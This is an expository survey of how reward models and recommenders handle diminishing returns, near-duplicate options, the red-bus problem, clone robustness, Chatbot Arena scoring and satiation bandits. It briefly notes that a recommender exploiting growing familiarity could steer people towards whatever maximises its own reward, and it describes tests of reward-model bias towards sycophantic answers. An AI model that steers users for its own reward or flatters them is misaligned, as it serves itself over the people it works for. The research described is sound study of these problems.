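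*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that shifts weight towards criteria a model doesn't yet meet, so it needs to measure how "saturated" each criterion is. It averages the criterion's scores across a group of answers, counting high-reward answers more, and divides by the maximum score. This measure depends on the level of the scores, whereas the paper's mathematical analysis of how weights affect training uses differences between two answers' scores. Adding three points to every accuracy score on a ten-point scale would raise the measured saturation by 0.3 but leave those differences unchanged.

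Huang and colleagues acknowledge that if a judge's scores are badly calibrated, the estimates of saturation will be wrong. For example, a judge who gives mediocre answers an 8 makes a criterion look nearly saturated. Even when a criterion scores 10, the top of the judge's scale, the reader might still benefit from further improvement.

A reward model trained on comparisons doesn't receive absolute levels of reward. In the Bradley-Terry model, only differences in reward matter, so people's choices between two answers don't show whether both are good or both are poor. To learn that an extra example has stopped helping, the model must be trained on comparisons between answers with different numbers of examples, starting from several different numbers.

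### Crossing two attributes

The most direct way to measure an interaction between two attributes is to give each one two levels and build the questions from all four combinations. For a medical answer, the attributes could be whether it names the right drug and whether it gives the right dose. The four answers then contain neither, the dose only, the drug only, or both, and are otherwise as similar as possible.

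The test relies on two comparisons. In one, raters choose between the answer with only the dose and the answer with neither the dose nor the drug. In the other, they choose between the answer with both and the answer with only the drug. If rewards are additive, the dose adds the same amount with or without the drug, so the same share of raters should choose the answer that includes it in each comparison. That holds for any mixture of raters with different tastes and any noise that depends only on the difference in reward, so this part of the test doesn't need the logistic formula.

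Suppose 52 per cent of raters choose the dose in the first comparison and 88 per cent in the second. The Bradley-Terry model converts these shares into gaps of 0.08 and 1.99, so the interaction is about 1.9. With 200 raters for each comparison, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 0.5. The size of the interaction depends on the model's formula, but further comparisons can test that formula. If 73 per cent of raters prefer the drug alone to neither, the formula predicts that 95 per cent will prefer both to the dose alone. If only 80 per cent do, the assumed scale is wrong.

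Designing the questions also avoids the problem that Gentzkow had to work around. Newspaper readers chose their own combinations, which made it hard to separate their tastes from the interaction between the papers. Here the designer randomly assigns raters to pairs, so keen and indifferent raters are equally common in both comparisons. The designer can also include combinations that ordinary data lack. Shops hardly ever sell a single shoe, and a competent chatbot hardly ever gives a dose without naming the drug.

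The same design measures diminishing returns if the two attributes are a first and a second copy of the same thing. For example, raters compare an answer containing one worked example with an answer containing none, and an answer containing two with an answer containing one. A smaller majority for the extra example in the second comparison indicates diminishing returns on the reward scale. A majority for the answer with one example means that the second example makes the answer worse, on any scale. To measure temporary satiation, the two attributes can be what someone ate yesterday and what they eat today.

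Testing every pair of attributes for interactions takes many questions. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and at 400 answers per pair, that is 18,000 answers, not counting any check on the scale or any test of interactions among three attributes. Designers therefore have to guess which pairs are likely to interact and focus their questions on those.

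## What do near-duplicate options do to a reward learner?

The goods in the earlier examples were parts of an outcome, and a person could have several at once. Whole options can also be substitutes. A commuter chooses one way to get to work each morning, and a second bus service replaces the first far more than it replaces the car. The standard choice model can't represent this difference because it treats all options as equally close substitutes.

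### The red bus and the blue bus

The standard formula divides e raised to each option's utility by the same sum over all available options, so the sum cancels in the ratio of two options' chances:

P(car) / P(bus) = e^(u(car) − u(bus))

The ratio of two options' choice probabilities doesn't depend on what else is available, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). A new option therefore takes the same proportion of users from every existing one. Suppose 60 per cent of commuters drive, 30 per cent cycle and 10 per cent take the bus. If a new tram attracts 20 per cent of all commuters, the model predicts that 48 per cent will still drive, 24 per cent will cycle and 8 per cent will take the bus, although a tram would probably attract a larger share of bus passengers than of drivers or cyclists.

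In the best-known counterexample, half of commuters drive and half take a red bus. A company then adds a blue bus that differs from the red one only in colour, and no commuter cares about the colour.

| Option | Before | After, in the standard model | After, with real riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Red bus | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Blue bus | – | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The model predicts that a third of drivers would switch to the bus if some of the buses were painted blue. The example goes back to Gérard Debreu, who in 1960 used two recordings of the same piece of music.

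*Analysis of Discrete Choice Models* (Feng, Li and Wang, 2015) explains that the formula assumes the random disturbances in different options' utilities are independent. This assumption fails for near-duplicates, because whatever puts a commuter off the red bus one morning will also put them off the blue one.

### Many ways to go right

Robotics researchers apply the same formula to movement and call it the Boltzmann model. The options are all the paths a person could take, and the probability of taking a path is proportional to e raised to its reward. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) point out that some regions contain many similar paths and others only a few, so the red-bus problem is inherent in the task.

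In one experiment, people chose a route around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good path on the left and its mirror image on the right, 47.5 per cent went left. Another 37 people had the same left path but three similar ones on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that only 23 per cent of them would go left, but 41 per cent did. If the extra paths had only divided up the people who would have gone right anyway, the figure would have stayed at 47.5 per cent. With so few people, the margin of error is about 16 points, so the result is enough to reject the Boltzmann prediction but not to rule out a smaller shift to the right.

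Their correction, LESS, reduces the weight of each path according to how much company it has:

P(path) ∝ e^R(path) / (total similarity of the path to all available paths)

The similarity between two paths falls smoothly as their features, such as how close each path comes to an obstacle, get further apart. If three paths on the right are interchangeable, each gets a third of the weight it would have alone.

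The correction matters most when a robot infers a reward from behaviour. Suppose there is one path on the left and nine near-identical ones on the right, and the robot considers whether the person likes going left or right. If they like left, e^R is 4 for the left path and 1 for each right path. If they like right, the values are swapped. In the Boltzmann model, a person takes the left path with probability 4/13 if they like left and 1/37 if they like right, so the robot treats that choice as 11-to-1 evidence that they like left. They take any given right path with probability 4/37 if they like right and 1/13 if they like left, so that choice is only 1.4-to-1 evidence that they like right. With LESS, either choice is 4-to-1 evidence.

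In simulations by Bobu and colleagues, whichever model the simulated people followed, LESS or Boltzmann, recovered the reward better. The case for LESS therefore depends on how real people choose. Twelve volunteers also guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. A robot can't list every path an arm could take, so it compares a demonstration with a random sample of paths. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent conclusions across samples of 100 paths or fewer. But when the researchers pooled all twelve demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. Nobody knew the volunteers' true rewards, so these tests couldn't measure accuracy.

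### Picking the best of several answers

Text has even more near-duplicates than movement, because almost any answer can be reworded. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows how these near-duplicates can lead a chatbot's training to favour answers that most people like less.

Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer one kind of answer, 40 per cent prefer another, and nobody cares which answer of their favourite kind they get. A company asks everyone to choose among two answers of the popular kind and one of the unpopular kind. The popular answers get 30 per cent each, and the unpopular one gets 40 per cent. A reward learner that assumes IIA then gives the unpopular answer a higher reward than either popular one, by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If the company had shown one answer of each kind, the popular answer's reward would have been about 0.41 higher than the unpopular one's.

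Xu and colleagues suggest that converting such picks into pairwise comparisons might help. The obvious conversion, which counts each pick as a win over both answers not picked, doesn't help, because the unpopular answer then beats a given popular one in 40 per cent of picks and loses to it in only 30 per cent. Asking each person to rank all three answers would work, because 60 per cent would put both popular answers above the unpopular one.

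The same failure occurs whenever the popular kind makes up a smaller share of the picks than of the answers shown, counting only menus that contain both kinds. If a chatbot already writes the popular kind 80 per cent of the time and people pick from four of its answers, training favours the unpopular kind unless at least about two-thirds of people prefer the popular one. The required majority is even larger if the chatbot already writes the popular kind more often than that.

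Xu and colleagues reproduced the failure in a real reward model, using the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?". GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also stood in for the human raters, and picked a GPT-4 answer about 70 per cent of the time. When trained on choices between one answer from each model, the reward model identified the preferred answer in about 70 per cent of test pairs. When trained on menus with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it did worse than chance and tended to score GPT-3.5 answers higher. The three GPT-4 answers had split their 70 per cent of the picks, so each won about 23 per cent, against 30 per cent for the GPT-3.5 answer. The experiment used only one question and deliberately lopsided menus, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

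RLHF usually compares responses in pairs, which avoids this version of the problem. But *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) uses the same formula to derive a training method for choices from larger menus. Customer-service staff produce this kind of data every day when they choose among suggested replies.

### Two answers at a time

Near-duplicates matter because they affect which pairs of answers end up in the data, even though a comparison of two answers has no third option to take votes from either. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that with unlimited data and no restriction on the reward's form, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their average win rate against the answers sampled for comparison, which voting theory calls the Borda count. An answer therefore moves up when the data contain more of the kind of rival it usually beats.

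*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example with three answers and three groups of raters. From best to worst, 40 per cent of raters rank the answers a, b, c, another 30 per cent rank them c, a, b, and the rest rank them b, c, a. With some noise in the choices, a beats b 64 per cent of the time, b beats c 64 per cent of the time, and c beats a 55 per cent of the time. Then someone adds an exact copy of c. In the table, a comparison between identical answers counts as half a win.

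| Answer | Average win rate, three answers | Average win rate, with a copy of c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 53.0% | 51.0% |
| b | 50.0% | 53.5% |
| c | 47.0% | 47.8% |

The copy adds a comparison that option b usually wins and one that option a usually loses, so the highest reward moves from a to b even though no rater has changed their mind.

Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding an answer close enough to an existing one changes the existing rewards by an arbitrarily small amount and gives the two answers almost the same reward. They prove that the standard fit lacks this property, even when the data contain the exact win rates.

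Copies would do no lasting harm if all raters shared one set of rewards and chose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, because enough data would reveal those rewards whichever pairs the company sampled. The harm arises when the numbers of copies are uneven and no single score per answer can reproduce the raters' preferences, as with the three groups above. Both conditions are plausible for chatbots. People disagree about many answers, and Halpern and colleagues note that a language model's answers cluster around a few ideas, and that the number of variants of each idea depends partly on how engineers sample and filter the answers.

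Adding an option that isn't a duplicate can also change which option RLHF favours. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), RLHF almost always chose the majority's favourite of two options, but switched almost entirely to the other when a third option entered the data.

To repair the standard fit, Procaccia and colleagues weight each answer by the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. In their illustration, answers are points in a square, and the answers at three of its corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third answer raises the total weight at that corner from 0.375 to 0.42. Without the weights, that corner's share of the data would have grown from a third to a half.

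Procaccia and colleagues tested the repair on descriptions of Paris, with an AI model playing raters who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. When near-copies were added to the data, the highest reward under the standard method shifted from romance to art, while the weighted rewards hardly changed. They designed the example to show the problem and make no claim about how often it occurs. The repair requires a measure of distance between answers and a definition of the space of all possible answers. An unusual answer with no close neighbours can get a large weight even if no chatbot would ever write another like it.

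Some training methods are more directly sensitive to duplicates. Xu and colleagues analyse one, inclusive learning, whose reward is the logarithm of the chatbot's own probability of writing an answer. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer an idea that the chatbot can express in 10 ways, and 40 per cent prefer one it can express in 100 ways. Training on comparisons between the two makes each version of the popular idea 1.5 times as likely as each version of the other, so the popular idea appears in only 15/115, or 13 per cent, of answers. Long answers have more possible wordings than short ones, so the method would favour length.

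### Putting similar options in groups

Economists' usual remedy is the nested logit, which puts similar options in a group whose disturbances are correlated. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how different the options in the group are. If the car and both buses have equal utility and the buses form a group, the car's share is

1 / (1 + 2^λ)

When λ is 1, the buses are as different from each other as from the car, and the car gets a third of commuters, as in the standard model. When λ is 0.5, the car gets 41 per cent, and as λ approaches 0, its share approaches half.

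A designer who uses a nested logit must group similar options beforehand. That is easy for buses but difficult for essays, which can share a conclusion, a structure or a tone. Models such as LESS replace the groups with a continuous measure of similarity, but that measure has to match what people treat as similar.

The groups are difficult to learn from pairwise comparisons alone, because pairs can't reveal the full pattern of correlations. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairs can't identify a mixture of rater types either, and identifying one requires rankings of three or more answers. Designers who collect larger menus to fit a better model should avoid analysing them with the standard formula, because it distorts the results most when menus are large.

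### Near-copies on a chatbot leaderboard

The nested logit also predicts that a small difference in quality will decide more votes between near-copies than between unrelated options, because disturbances that two options share cancel out when someone compares them. The formula captures this by dividing the difference in utility by λ.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. The site gives each model one Bradley-Terry score. The log-odds between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied, relative to votes between unrelated models. The figure was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7 per cent of its decisive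 votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3 per cent.

These figures leave out ties, which are also more common between related models. With ties included, the figure for versions falls to 1.21. A smaller set of votes from 2025 shows an effect in the same direction but is less precise. Correcting the scores barely changes the leaderboard, because about 89 per cent of votes are between unrelated models. The error matters more to a company that uses the scores to judge how much its new version improves on the old one.

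Arena voters never see three answers, so Bakshi and colleagues tested the red-bus prediction with four AI judges. When a near-copy of answer A replaced an unrelated answer C, the log-odds of choosing answer B over A rose by 0.10. Perfect duplicates of equal quality would raise them by ln 2, or 0.69, so the near-copies produced only a small part of that effect. When the researchers compared choices within each prompt, the rise was just 0.03 and could be zero, so part of the effect may arise because related models do well on the same questions. AI judges may also be poor substitutes for people. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested six axioms of rational choice and found that models followed IIA least. The worst violations came from models that tended to choose an option for its label or position.

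Whether reward models make the same error is still unknown. An Arena score averages a language model's performance over many prompts, while a reward model scores one answer to one prompt. But the two answers in an RLHF comparison often come from the same chatbot, which makes them near-copies. In a set of human comparisons of summaries, Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between two summaries from the same model were 1.17 times as decisive as expected, though the effect wasn't clear in the training portion of the data alone. If the effect is real, a reward model trained on both similar and dissimilar pairs will overstate the differences between similar answers relative to those between dissimilar ones.

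## How do recommender systems deal with boredom and repetition?

Repeating a song is the extreme case of recommending duplicates. If a recommender scores each item separately, for example by the chance of a click, and shows the items with the highest scores, it treats the value of a list as the sum of the items' values. If the scores also ignore what the person has recently watched or heard, it treats value over time as a sum too.

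Researchers often study recommendations over time as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. In the standard version, each arm's average reward stays fixed, so the best strategy is to find the best arm and keep choosing it. That may suit a medical trial, but it would make a music service play the same song over and over. Researchers still use this assumption. For example, *Bandits with Single-Peaked Preferences and Limited Resources* (2025) treats a user's satisfaction with an item as stationary over time and aims to maximize the total.

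### Boredom that wears off

Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, gave each item a satiation level, s, which is zero until the first play and then follows the rule

sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₁)

Here u is 1 if the system played the item on that step and 0 otherwise, and γ is the share of satiation that lasts from one step to the next. The full model also adds random noise. Playing the item gives a reward of b − λsₜ, where b is its base reward and λ is how much satiation reduces enjoyment.

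Suppose two songs each have a base reward of 10, with λ = 4, γ = 0.5 and no noise. After one play, the first song's satiation is 0.5 × (0 + 1) = 0.5, so playing it again immediately gives a reward of 10 − 4 × 0.5 = 8. Satiation then rises to 0.5 × (0.5 + 1) = 0.75, and a third play in a row gives a reward of 7.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One song repeated | 10 | 8 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.25 | 6.13 | 6 |
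| Two songs alternating | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8.75 | 8.75 | 8.67 |

Alternating gives each song a step of rest, when its satiation halves and no new play adds to it. Its satiation just before each play settles at 1/3 instead of rising to 1.

The total reward can also be written as a sum over pairs of plays. Two plays of the same song d steps apart lower the total by λγᵈ, which is 2 for consecutive plays, 1 if there is one step between them and 0.5 if there are two. Four plays in a row therefore give a total reward of 40 − (3 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 0.5) = 31.5, the same as 10 + 8 + 7 + 6.5. By the bundle test, the plays are substitutes, and plays nearer in time are closer substitutes. SHOPPER's baskets also have a term for each item and a term for each pair, but here the pair terms are never positive.

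### What fixed preferences would imply

A learner that assumes fixed preferences estimates a song's value by averaging the song's past rewards, so those estimates depend on the order in which someone heard the songs.

Suppose a listener hears song A ten times in a row and then song B once. A's average reward is 6.8 and B's is 10, so the learner estimates that B is much better, although the songs are equally good. If it always plays the song with the higher average, it will play B nine more times before B's average also falls to 6.8. By then A's reward has recovered to almost 10. The learner keeps switching songs after about ten plays and averages about 6.8 per play, while alternating the songs every play would average 8.67.

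If the listener had heard the songs alternately, both averages would have settled near 8.7. The learner would correctly rate the songs as equally good but would predict 8.7 per play for A played alone, when the true figure is 6. A's rank against other songs also depends on the play history, since a third song that always scores 7 looks better than A after a long run of A but worse after a period of alternation.

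### Planning around boredom

Even when a system knows b, λ and γ for every item, finding the best sequence is hard because each play changes the value of later ones. With five songs and 30 steps, there are about 10²¹ possible sequences. Liu and colleagues write the problem as an integer program, and a commercial solver took 1,610 seconds to find the best of these sequences.

The obvious shortcut is the greedy policy, which always picks the item with the highest immediate reward. This is provably optimal when all items have the same base reward, the same λ and the same γ, and no noise affects satiation. The greedy policy then cycles through the items in a fixed order, and can be followed without knowing the parameter values.

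When users like some items more than others, it can be better to wait before repeating a favourite. Suppose song A is as before, and song C always scores 7.5. Over three steps, the greedy policy plays A for 10, A again for 8 because that beats 7.5, and then C, which totals 25.5. Playing A, C, A scores 10 + 7.5 + 9 = 26.5. A compromise is to plan a few steps ahead, carry out that plan and then make another. In simulations with five items and 30 steps, planning up to 15 steps ahead took less than two seconds and scored nearly as high as the best sequence.

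A real service doesn't know the parameters. Liu and colleagues' algorithm, Explore-Estimate-Plan, begins by playing each item many times in a row. The first play gives the base reward, because satiation starts at zero. The algorithm then records how far each later reward falls short of the first. For song A, these shortfalls are 0, 2, 3 and 3.5. The update rule implies that

next shortfall = γ × current shortfall + λγ

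apart from noise, so a straight-line fit to consecutive shortfalls recovers the parameters. Here the slope is 0.5 and the intercept is 2, which gives γ = 0.5 and λ = 2/0.5 = 4. The algorithm uses these estimates to plan the remaining steps.

The algorithm's regret, or total shortfall against a better-informed planner, grows roughly in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the number of steps. If T is a thousand times larger, total regret is about a hundred times larger, so the average regret per step falls to a tenth. But the comparison restarts every few steps from the user's current satiation, so it doesn't count the effect of boredom carried over from earlier. Exploration also bores the user, because the algorithm repeats items to learn about them. With five items and 400 steps, it plays each item about a dozen times in a row before it starts planning. Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm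 only on simulated users who followed the model exactly.

The model also treats boredom with one item as unrelated to boredom with another, but someone who is sick of one pizzeria probably doesn't want to visit a different one. *Show Me the Money* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2014) had already let boredom carry over between similar products in a model of online shops. It multiplies the chance that a customer buys a product by β^M, where β is between 0 and 1 and each past recommendation of anything in the same class adds 1/d to M, d being its age in days. If β is 0.5, recommending any smartphone yesterday halves the chance that the customer buys one recommended today, and recommending another the day before yesterday as well cuts the chance to 35 per cent of its original value.

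A more general model describes both the actions and the user's hidden state with lists of numbers, so one recommendation can affect the value of many related ones. Hwang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics*, reduced the regret in this model from roughly T^(2/3) to roughly √T. The earlier method began with a long phase of random recommendations and then followed a fixed plan. The new method works in short blocks, updating its estimates after each one, and chooses the next block by assuming that uncertain options are as good as the data plausibly allow. The proof requires the influence of old actions to fade exponentially, as satiation does in the song example.

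### Fifty comics in half an hour

*A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption that people's preferences are fixed. The team, which included the researchers behind the rebounding model, recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed data from the 316 who passed attention checks. Each participant read 50 comics from five series in under 30 minutes and rated their enjoyment of each comic from 1 to 9. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of seven ways of choosing the order. In one group, participants chose the next series themselves, and in four others a bandit algorithm chose it.

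The main test compared the remaining two groups, which read the same ten comics from each series in different orders. One group of 40 people cycled through the series, while the other, of 38, read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. If preferences were fixed, the two groups' average ratings for each series should have differed only by chance. The table shows how much higher the cycling group's ratings were. "Daily readers" read comics every day, and "light readers" are everyone else.

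| Comic series | All participants | Light readers | Daily readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political (liberal) | +0.57 | +1.48 | −0.66 |
| Political (conservative) | +0.45 | +1.27 | −0.69 |
| Family | +0.29 | +0.78 | −0.39 |
| Gag | +0.13 | +0.64 | −0.56 |
| Office | +0.05 | +0.55 | −0.65 |

The paper reports significant differences for the first three series and concludes that preferences are not fixed, but the overall evidence is weaker than this suggests. Across all five series, the cycling group's ratings were 0.30 points higher on average. Most participants' total scores were between about 200 and 420, which implies a standard error of about 0.25 for that difference, so it could easily be due to chance. The paper's confidence intervals are narrower because they come from resampling individual ratings, which ignores that some people rate everything higher than others do.

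The split by reading habits is more striking. Light readers preferred variety in all five series, by 0.94 points on average, about three times the standard error for a group of their size, assuming the same spread. Daily readers preferred repetition in all five, though by less. If the split is real, averaging over both kinds of reader hides two opposite effects. However, the researchers made this comparison after seeing the main result, and the two groups included only 33 daily readers in total.

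Even a clear difference wouldn't prove that people tire of a series. In the group that read one series at a time, participants reached the last series after reading 40 comics, so general tiredness would lower its ratings most. Such tiredness would still violate the assumption of fixed preferences, but switching series wouldn't relieve it. The researchers also acknowledge that people rarely read 50 comics in a sitting.

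### Variety within one list

Varying a list of recommendations can be useful even if the user never gets bored. Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, explain that this is because people use only a few of the items on a list. In their example, which builds on a thought experiment by the Netflix researcher Harald Steck, someone wants a romance film with probability 0.7 and an action film with probability 0.3. Films of the wrong kind are worth nothing to them that evening. Films of the right kind have values drawn at random from an exponential distribution, so most are modest and a few are very high.

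Suppose the average value is 1, the list has ten places, and the person will watch only the best film. The recommender could maximise the expected total value of all ten films or the expected value of the best one.

| List | Expected total | Expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 10 romance | 7.0 | 2.05 |
| 7 romance, 3 action | 5.8 | 2.37 |
| 5 romance, 5 action | 5.0 | 2.28 |

The films' total value is highest when every film is a romance, because each romance is worth 0.7 on average and each action film 0.3. But the expected value of the best film is highest with seven romances and three action films, the same proportions as the person's tastes. Each additional romance adds less, because it helps only if it turns out better than all the other films. The first romance adds 0.7 to the expected best value, the second 0.35 and the third 0.23. The first action film adds 0.3, so it should be added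 before the third romance.

The right amount of variety depends on how much better the best of many films tends to be than the best of a few. If values are spread evenly between zero and a fixed maximum, the best of three or four romances is already close to that maximum, and the ideal share of romances in a long list falls to about 60 per cent. If a few films are enormously better than the rest, it is worth including more films from the genre the user is more likely to want, and the share of romances can rise well above 70 per cent.

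Peng and colleagues also explain why supermarkets give more space to ice cream than to milk, although more shoppers want milk. Almost any milk will satisfy someone who wants milk, whereas people are particular about ice cream. Suppose a carton of milk satisfies a milk buyer with probability 0.9, and a tub of ice cream satisfies an ice-cream buyer with probability 0.2. To maximise the chance that a shopper finds something they like, a large shop should stock about ten times as many ice creams as milks. In the limit of a very large shop, this ratio doesn't depend on how many people want each product.

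This kind of variety is a hedge against uncertainty about what the person wants. If the recommender knew which film the person wanted, it could show only that one. Boredom calls for variety even without this uncertainty, because a system that knew a listener's tastes perfectly would still need to rotate songs. Peng and colleagues deliberately leave out any taste for variety itself and assume that each person wants exactly one type of item at a time. They therefore show that a sum of scores produces too little variety even without boredom.

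Mathematicians call a value function submodular if an item never adds more to a list than it would add to a shorter version of the same list. The value of the best item on a list is submodular. A plain sum is a borderline case, because each item adds the same amount to any list. If a submodular function also never falls as the list gets longer, a system can build the list by repeatedly adding the item that contributes most, and the result is guaranteed to have at least 63 per cent of the best possible value. This guarantee does not hold if some items are complements.

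Many companies use a determinantal point process, or DPP, to choose varied lists. It puts the items' relevance on the diagonal of a matrix and their similarities elsewhere, then favours sets of items for which the matrix has a large determinant. For two items, the determinant is

relevance of A × relevance of B − (similarity of A and B)²

Suppose a user likes kitchens, and a recommender must choose two photos to show them. Two similar kitchen photos have relevances of 1 and 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8. A garden photo has a relevance of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.1 to the first kitchen. Choosing by total relevance would select the two kitchens. A determinantal point process (DPP) instead scores each pair by a determinant, which is the product of the two relevances minus the square of the similarity. The two kitchens score 0.26, while the first kitchen and the garden score 0.69, so the DPP favours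 the pair with the garden. Because the squared similarity is subtracted, it can only lower a pair's score, so this method can represent substitutes but not complements.

### Experiments on Pinterest and Instagram

In 2021, the image-sharing service Pinterest added a determinantal point process (DPP) to its main feed to make the feed more diverse. He, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution of Multi-Objective Optimization at Pinterest Home Feed* that when Pinterest's engineers later tested removing the DPP, users saved more images on the first day, but by the second week they were saving fewer than users who still had it. Removing it also reduced a measure of time spent by more than 2 per cent after the first week. A one-day experiment would therefore have favoured ranking each item by its own score. The post doesn't give the number of users or the size of the change in saves.

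The engineers describe a feedback loop that makes the problem worse. Users who see less varied images also click and save less varied images, and a system that learns from these records then recommends even less variety. In early 2025, Pinterest replaced the DPP with a method that goes down the feed and lowers an image's score if its themes have already appeared too often nearby. The new method is faster and can compare images by their appearance, text and connections to other images.

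Instagram has a simpler rule for notifications. It multiplies a notification's predicted relevance by a penalty factor for each way in which the notification resembles a recent one, according to Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025). If the factor is 0.7 for the same author and 0.8 for the same type of post, a notification that matches on both loses 44 per cent of its relevance. One with a relevance of 10 would then rank below an unrelated one with a relevance of 6.

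Meta reports that the new framework sent fewer notifications and raised the share that people clicked on, but gives no figures. The higher click rate is weak evidence that variety helped, because leaving out the least interesting notifications can raise the rate on its own. The penalties don't yet grow as similar notifications arrive more often or closer together, though Meta plans to add this. The rebounding model already has both features.

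Unfamiliar content can also have diminishing returns. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (Ayiku, Emebo and Osei, 2026) compared four recommendation methods on old records of film ratings and music listening. As the recommendations became more varied, the measures of user benefit often levelled off, fluctuated or fell, and this happened sooner for users with short histories. But the people in these records never saw the recommendations. One of the two measures was whether a list contained the item the person later chose, and a list of unfamiliar items will contain it less often. The study therefore can't show how people would react to more novelty.

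### When repetition is welcome

People may come to like some things more with repetition, as when a listener develops a taste for a genre of music or a shopper becomes loyal to a brand. *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2024) studies a model in which people choose from menus and their past choices, especially recent ones, affect what they like. In one version, people generally become more likely to choose an item as it becomes more familiar. The paper gives an algorithm that, over a long period, gets the recommender almost as much reward as if it could impose nearly any fixed mix of choices on the person. Because the reward is the recommender's, a system that exploits growing familiarity could steer people towards whatever brings it the most reward, whether or not they end up better off.

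Another Pinterest experiment provides evidence that real users value repetition. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a recommender trained to predict whether people would return to images they had saved. In a two-month controlled test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited images rose by 0.95 to 1.42 per cent. A rule that penalised everything a user had already seen would counteract this small gain. Returning to a saved recipe is different from seeing it unprompted five times in a row, so the results of the two Pinterest experiments can both be right.

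Simulated users can't settle how common it is for people to like something more as they see more of it. In *SimUSER* (2025), language models played users who saw only action and horror films, and these simulated users tended to rate those genres higher after scrolling through more than 20 pages. This shows that the simulation can reproduce a known psychological effect, but not how strong the effect is in people.

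The rebounding model allows satiation only to lower enjoyment, and its learning algorithm would mistake a growing taste for boredom. Suppose a song gives enjoyment of 10, 12, 13 and 13.5 on consecutive plays. The shortfalls are now 0, −2, −3 and −3.5, and the straight-line fit has a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −2. The formula sets λ to the absolute value of the intercept divided by the slope, which is 4 again. The algorithm would therefore rotate the song away even though the listener enjoys it more with each play. Keeping the negative sign would fix this case. Liu and colleagues mention brand loyalty as an effect that future models could cover.

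Falling engagement has several possible causes. A customer who has just bought a phone stops clicking on phones because they no longer need one. Someone may also be tired of the whole session. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026) models this with simulated users who start each session with a fixed amount of energy, use some on every action and leave when it runs out. Switching genres in response to such a drop would not address its cause.

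A service can distinguish some of these causes by resting an item for random lengths of time and then showing it again. In the song example, six plays in a row bring the reward down to about 6.1, and after two steps of other songs it should be back to about 9. If the listener is tired of the whole session, other songs will also get lower ratings, and the first song's rating won't recover until they take a break. If they have permanently lost interest in that song, rest won't help, but they will enjoy the other songs as much as before. A recommender that permanently drops a song after the first decline never collects the data to tell these cases apart.

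## Do reward models learn when more of a good quality stops helping?

Diminishing returns also occur within a single answer. The first example in an explanation makes it clearer, the fifth adds little, and the twentieth makes it harder to follow. A reward model that reads the whole answer can represent this pattern, but whether it learns the pattern depends on the pairs of answers in its training data.

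### Two gaps in the training data

Preference data often cover a narrow range. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, the median answer is 57 words long and a length cap cut off 12.9 per cent of answers in mid-sentence. In data like these, longer answers are usually more complete, and hardly any are too long. A reward model trained on such data would learn that longer is better, which is correct for answers about as long as those in the data. If a company then trains a chatbot on this reward, its answers can grow longer than any that people rated, and the reward model's scores for them are extrapolations, like the straight line in the earlier answer-length example.

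Qualities also tend to occur together. Suppose every extra 50 words in the training answers brings one more useful fact. A reward model that scores answers by their number of useful facts will then fit people's choices as well as one that scores them by length. Their scores differ only when an answer has more words but no more facts, and the training data contain no such answers.

### Rewriting answers one quality at a time

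Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built pairs of responses that separate five qualities: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user too readily) and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

For each question, GPT-4o wrote an answer and then rewrote it to increase only one quality, such as length. Because rewriting also makes small unintended changes, GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to reduce that quality. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions and left out the original, so that both texts in each pair had been rewritten.

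Each quality had 100 pairs. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, and the vagueness questions were about research on language processing. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers then ran the same pairs through four reward models and three AI judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

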